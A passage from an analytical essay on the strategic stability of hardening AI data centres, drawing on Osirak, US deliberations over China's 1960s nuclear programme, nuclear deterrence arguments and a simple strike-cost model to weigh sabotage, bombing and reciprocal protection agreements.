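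### Osirak and the effect of a successful strike

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The Israeli government said it could not wait until the reactor was running, because bombing it then might spread radioactive material over the city. This danger to civilians gave Israel a reason to strike early, just as the prospect of the target being hardened would have. Iraq was also at war with Iran and had no nuclear weapons, so it could do little to retaliate.

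After the raid destroyed the reactor, Saddam Hussein's government began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, mainly with electromagnets at sites that inspectors did not know about. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000. Other Iraqi scientists and outside experts have questioned his reliability, but the expansion is well established. Coalition aircraft missed much of the programme in the 1991 Gulf War, and UN inspectors dismantled it afterwards.

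Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is still disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons option before the attack, and that the attack turned this into a determined programme. Osirak was also subject to international inspection and poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. Supporters of the raid reply that Saddam might have had a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait in 1990 if the raid had not happened. Iraq's secret programme had not produced a weapon by then, but nobody can know what it would have achieved with a working reactor.

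The strike model is hard to apply here because it is unclear what counts as success. The raid had a high chance of destroying the building but a much lower chance of ending the programme. It also made Iraq more determined and its work harder to find, which in the model means a higher *q* and a lower *p* the next time. A state that bombed a rival's AI data centres might similarly face a better-hidden programme with much stronger political support.

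### China's nuclear programme in the 1960s

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s but decided against it. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by teams from Taiwan.

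Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the strongest case against an attack. In 1964 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risk. The United States might also fail to find every plant, so an attack would probably only delay China's programme. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, but left open the possibility of attacking if war broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

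The officials' reasoning matches the model closely. They thought *V* was fairly small, *C* was large and *p* was doubtful. They were right to doubt their intelligence reports, since American analysts had expected China to test a plutonium bomb and it tested a uranium one.

China's later construction is evidence that the dangerous period is not inevitable. From 1964 it moved strategic industries deep into the interior, and from the late 1960s it spent more than 15 years digging an underground plutonium complex near Fuling, which it never finished. Soviet officials asked foreign governments in 1969 how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but no attack followed. Nobody bombed Iran's Fordow plant in the years between its exposure and its completion either.

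In these cases the possible attackers expected a high cost, saw other ways to manage the danger or doubted that a strike would work. China already had nuclear weapons when digging began at Fuling, which raised *C* for everyone. The window therefore gives a state a reason to attack sooner, but only a state that was already close to attacking is likely to act on it.

### Whether nuclear weapons still deter

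Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues gives a reason to expect the United States and China to stay well below that point. He argues that AGI will not free its owner from the danger of nuclear retaliation. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

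On this view, the loser of the AI race would keep its independence, so *V* is smaller than many people fear. Attacking a nuclear power would still be very dangerous, so *C* stays high. If *V* fell from 100 to 40 and *C* were 50, even a strike on the unfinished bunker would be worth only about 22, less than half of *C*.

Fearon also considers whether AGI could disarm an enemy with a cyberattack. He expects the effects on command systems to be temporary, so the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. If AGI made missile submarines easier to find at sea, a state could move them into large lakes. Such measures should preserve deterrence, though he accepts that the arms race they cause could itself be dangerous.

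An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view, arguing that mutual destruction no longer deters leaders who regard losing their country's sovereignty as worse than nuclear war. Fearon would presumably answer that a country with secure nuclear weapons would not lose its sovereignty. That seems right, but it prevents an attack only if the country's leaders believe it.

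Those beliefs are most likely to fail in a crisis. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about two governments that each fear the other will strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, so both sides could expect to win. Rendall and his co-authors worry that states losing ground might hand launch decisions to AI, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

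Protecting a data centre could reduce the fears that lead to a first strike or add to them. Its owner has less reason to act quickly on an ambiguous warning of attack. But if the rival thinks the computers inside are about to find its submarines, it may fear for its nuclear weapons as well as its position in the AI race.

### Strikes that look like nuclear attacks

An attack on computing could also damage nuclear forces by accident. James Acton described this danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, radars and communications. If an attacker hits one of these to win a conventional battle, the victim may think the attacker is trying to blind it before a nuclear strike. The victim may then disperse or prepare its nuclear weapons, which can alarm the attacker.

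Governments normally keep launch systems separate from commercial clouds, and Fearon notes that nuclear weapons must already have little connection to outside networks. A strike on a training site is therefore unlikely to cut off launch orders directly. The greater risk is that an attacker trying to shut down a well-protected data centre might instead target the regional grid or fibre routes, which a command post or radar could also depend on. Governments could reduce this risk by giving nuclear systems their own power and communications, and by keeping military warning or command software out of buildings that house large AI projects.

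An attack on a hardened site could also be mistaken for a nuclear one. The B-2 bomber, which dropped the GBU-57s on Iran, can also carry nuclear bombs. Chinese radar operators who saw B-2s flying towards Inner Mongolia would not know whether the target was Huawei's AI site at Horinger or the nuclear missile silos China has built in the same region. An American commander would have a similar problem with an intercontinental missile from China, since China built those missiles to carry nuclear warheads. By contrast, an exposed site near a border could be vulnerable to cheap drones, which nobody would mistake for a nuclear attack.

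Protection can change the type of attack as well as its likelihood. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM-style deterrence would depend solely on threats of missile attack. They consider that dangerously unstable.

An extension of the model shows this. Suppose an alarmed state (*q* = 0.7, *V* = 100) can try sabotage, with a 0.3 chance of success and a cost of 2, or bomb an exposed site, with a 0.8 chance and a cost of 50. Sabotage has a net value of 19 and bombing 6, so the state chooses sabotage. If better cybersecurity and staff checks cut the chance of successful sabotage to 0.02, sabotage is no longer worthwhile and the state bombs the site. If the owner instead buries the site and leaves its other security unchanged, bombing is no longer worthwhile and the state still chooses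 sabotage.

An owner who plans to do both therefore has a reason to harden the building before perfecting its other defences. That reason is weak, because poor cybersecurity also lets in thieves and criminals. States may also be less willing to attack than one would expect from the numbers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that most past sabotage took place in wartime and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China.

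### Gradual and reciprocal protection

An owner could try to avoid the dangerous period by adding protection slowly. Screens and spare transformers have ordinary uses, so they can lower *p* a little without raising *q* much. Small steps also give a worried state time to find out what its rival is doing.

In the model, striking an unfinished bunker at once has a net value of 36 if the loss from war is 20. Suppose the state could instead wait a year and learn for certain whether its rival would gain dominance. If *p* were still 0.8, waiting would be worth 0.7 × (80 − 20) = 42, so the state would wait. If the owner finished the bunker in that year and *p* fell to 0.3, waiting would be worth only 7, and the state would strike now. The two options would be equal if *p* fell to about 0.71. Gradual construction therefore works best when inspectors can answer the state's questions before the next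 important stage of digging. Real inspections would not give certainty, so each stage would have to be smaller still.

But slow construction also gives a rival state more years in which to attack. A 2 per cent annual risk over ten years adds up to about an 18 per cent risk of attack, compared with 14 per cent for a 5 per cent annual risk over three years. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a related argument about AGI itself in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, where she says that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. An owner who announced a bunker and built it quickly might be safer than one who dug for a decade without explanation. Building quickly in secret would be riskier, because a rival that discovered the work would have little time to learn its purpose before losing its chance to attack.

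Reciprocal protection would address the advantage one side gains by hardening alone. Washington and Beijing could agree to bury or fortify sites in matching stages, with neither starting a new stage until inspectors had confirmed that the other had finished the previous one. Reciprocal protection would also support the no-attack pledge that Mazarr proposes, because an attack that broke the pledge would do less damage.

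The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a matching stage. The United States has far more AI computing than China, so if each country protected a tenth of its capacity, the United States would have much more protected computing. If each protected the same number of chips, China would soon have most of its computing underground while most American computing was still exposed. Because it is behind, China would probably also want something in return, such as limits on what the protected American computers could do.

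The two governments could instead agree to harden only the sites that run hospitals, banks and other everyday services, and leave the largest training sites exposed. This would make attacks meant to coerce a society less useful, while leaving each government some ability to interrupt the other's bid for superintelligence. The arrangement might satisfy MAIM's proponents better than the RAND researchers, who want to protect AI development too. The distinction between the two kinds of site would also be hard to maintain, because a hardened site that serves customers could also run thousands of automated AI researchers.
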